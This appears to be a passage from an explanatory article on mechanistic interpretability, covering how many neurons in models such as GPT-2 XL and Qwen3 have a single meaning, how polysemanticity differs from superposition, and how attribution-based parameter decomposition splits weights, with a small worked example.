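For language models, the most comparable figures are for GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The better-known estimate of 90% is for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. A post on thezvi, the newsletter of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

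Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reported. He finds its definition of a single meaning too loose, and he worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If different circuits use a neuron or an SAE feature for different purposes, no label based on that unit alone can be complete.

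*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the claim about neurons measurable. The study traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons it affects, then grouped its activations by the role they play. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run increased the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the influence comes from strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

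AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and other models used these descriptions to tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Predicting the strength of each activation is harder. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

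Not everyone accepts that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated patterns, are the exception. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons are polysemantic and criticises methods that give each neuron only one description. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats polysemantic neurons as one of the main obstacles to reading a model's weights directly, because a neuron contributes to different features in different contexts.

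Readable neurons would also not rule out superposition. Every MLP neuron could have one clear meaning while the residual stream still held far more features than it has dimensions, and the layer-by-layer strategy would then still need a way to decompose the stream. Superposition and polysemanticity are separate, as the title of *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests. For example, if two features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) across two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because there are no more features than neurons.

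### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap define a neuron's meaning by what it later contributes to the output as well as by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

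They also tested whether the same output means the same thing in different layers, by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Two separately trained SAEs have no common vocabulary, but neurons in different layers seem to write in nearly the same one, which should make layers easier to connect. The result also makes the pessimistic view less likely, at least for what MLP layers write, because a vector's meaning should change more when it moves if the right description of it depends closely on which layer reads it next.

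Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a researcher can often interpret the parts of a mechanism, but there may be many of them.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons were generally better than keyword or similarity searches at detecting harmful text. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than neurons, but neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model. This is a strong result for a method that needs no dictionary or labels of its own. It doesn't show that neurons are the right decomposition, because directions that only overlap with the right ones can also work well for detection and steering.

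### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq drew a different conclusion from the animal example. If circuits don't share a set of directions, researchers could look for the circuits first, then see which directions each one reads and writes. Parameter decomposition tries to do this by splitting up the network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and others at Apollo Research developed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD).

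The method looks for components P₁ to Pₙ, each as large as the original set of weights W, that together satisfy three conditions. They must add up to W. On any one input, a few of them must be enough to produce the original output. And each component should be simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank, so that they read and write only a few directions. In outline, the loss is

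loss = ‖W − (P₁ + … + Pₙ)‖² + α × (output error with only the active components) + β × (complexity of the active components)

where the active components are those that matter most on the input.

Suppose a layer has two neurons that read from the plane of size and furriness. One reads the size direction and the other reads the bear direction, so the rows of the weight matrix are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Each neuron fires only if its reading is above 0.9. A large economy has the activation (1, 0), which gives readings of 1 and 0.8, so only the size neuron fires. A bear has the activation (0.8, 0.6), which gives readings of 0.8 and 1, so only the bear neuron fires.

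Splitting the matrix by rows gives one component for each neuron, and each of the two inputs needs only one component. Splitting it by columns puts the weights on the first coordinate in one component and the weights on the second in the other. These two components still add up to W, but the bear input needs both, because the first alone gives the bear neuron a value of only 0.64. The loss therefore favours the split by rows, from which a researcher can identify one attribute and one animal.

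The two directions don't have to rebuild the activations, so it doesn't matter that they come from different dictionaries. An elephant, at (0.8, −0.6), gives readings of 0.8 and 0.28 and activates neither neuron. An SAE would still have to represent the elephant, but here no component needs to be active. The components in this small example are the neurons, but in a larger network a component can cover several neurons that always work together, such as the ten that approximate x².

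Parameter decomposition therefore starts from the premises about later use and about different circuits, and tries to remove the difficulty they create. The first premise still holds, because several ways of splitting the weights may score about equally well. The method also still depends on data. The loss tests components on a set of inputs, so it provides little evidence about a mechanism that none of those inputs uses.

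One reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post doubted that knowing the weights could ever be enough for safety. Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights may be harmless with one set of inputs and dangerous with another. This is a reason to study activations as well as weights, but not to decompose activations first.

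The more immediate problem is size. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer with 40,000 neurons and a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. The layer's input matrix alone has 400 million weights, compared with 40,000 activations per token. Training can also be difficult. The researcher who described attribution penalties as brittle and painful to train had encountered them in this weight-splitting project. The first tests of APD used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Such tests are a good way to check whether the method finds the right components, but they don't show that it works on a language model.

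Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects no single tool to replace the others, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He would use parameter decomposition for attention, and considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already. For the residual stream, he favours methods that find subspaces of a few dimensions instead of single directions. In a vision model, such a method gives "rabbit" several dimensions, with the ears in one part of the subspace and the face in another. The method drops the assumption that a feature is a single number, but it still decomposes activations. Researchers who combined these tools would have to link three different kinds of units into one circuit.
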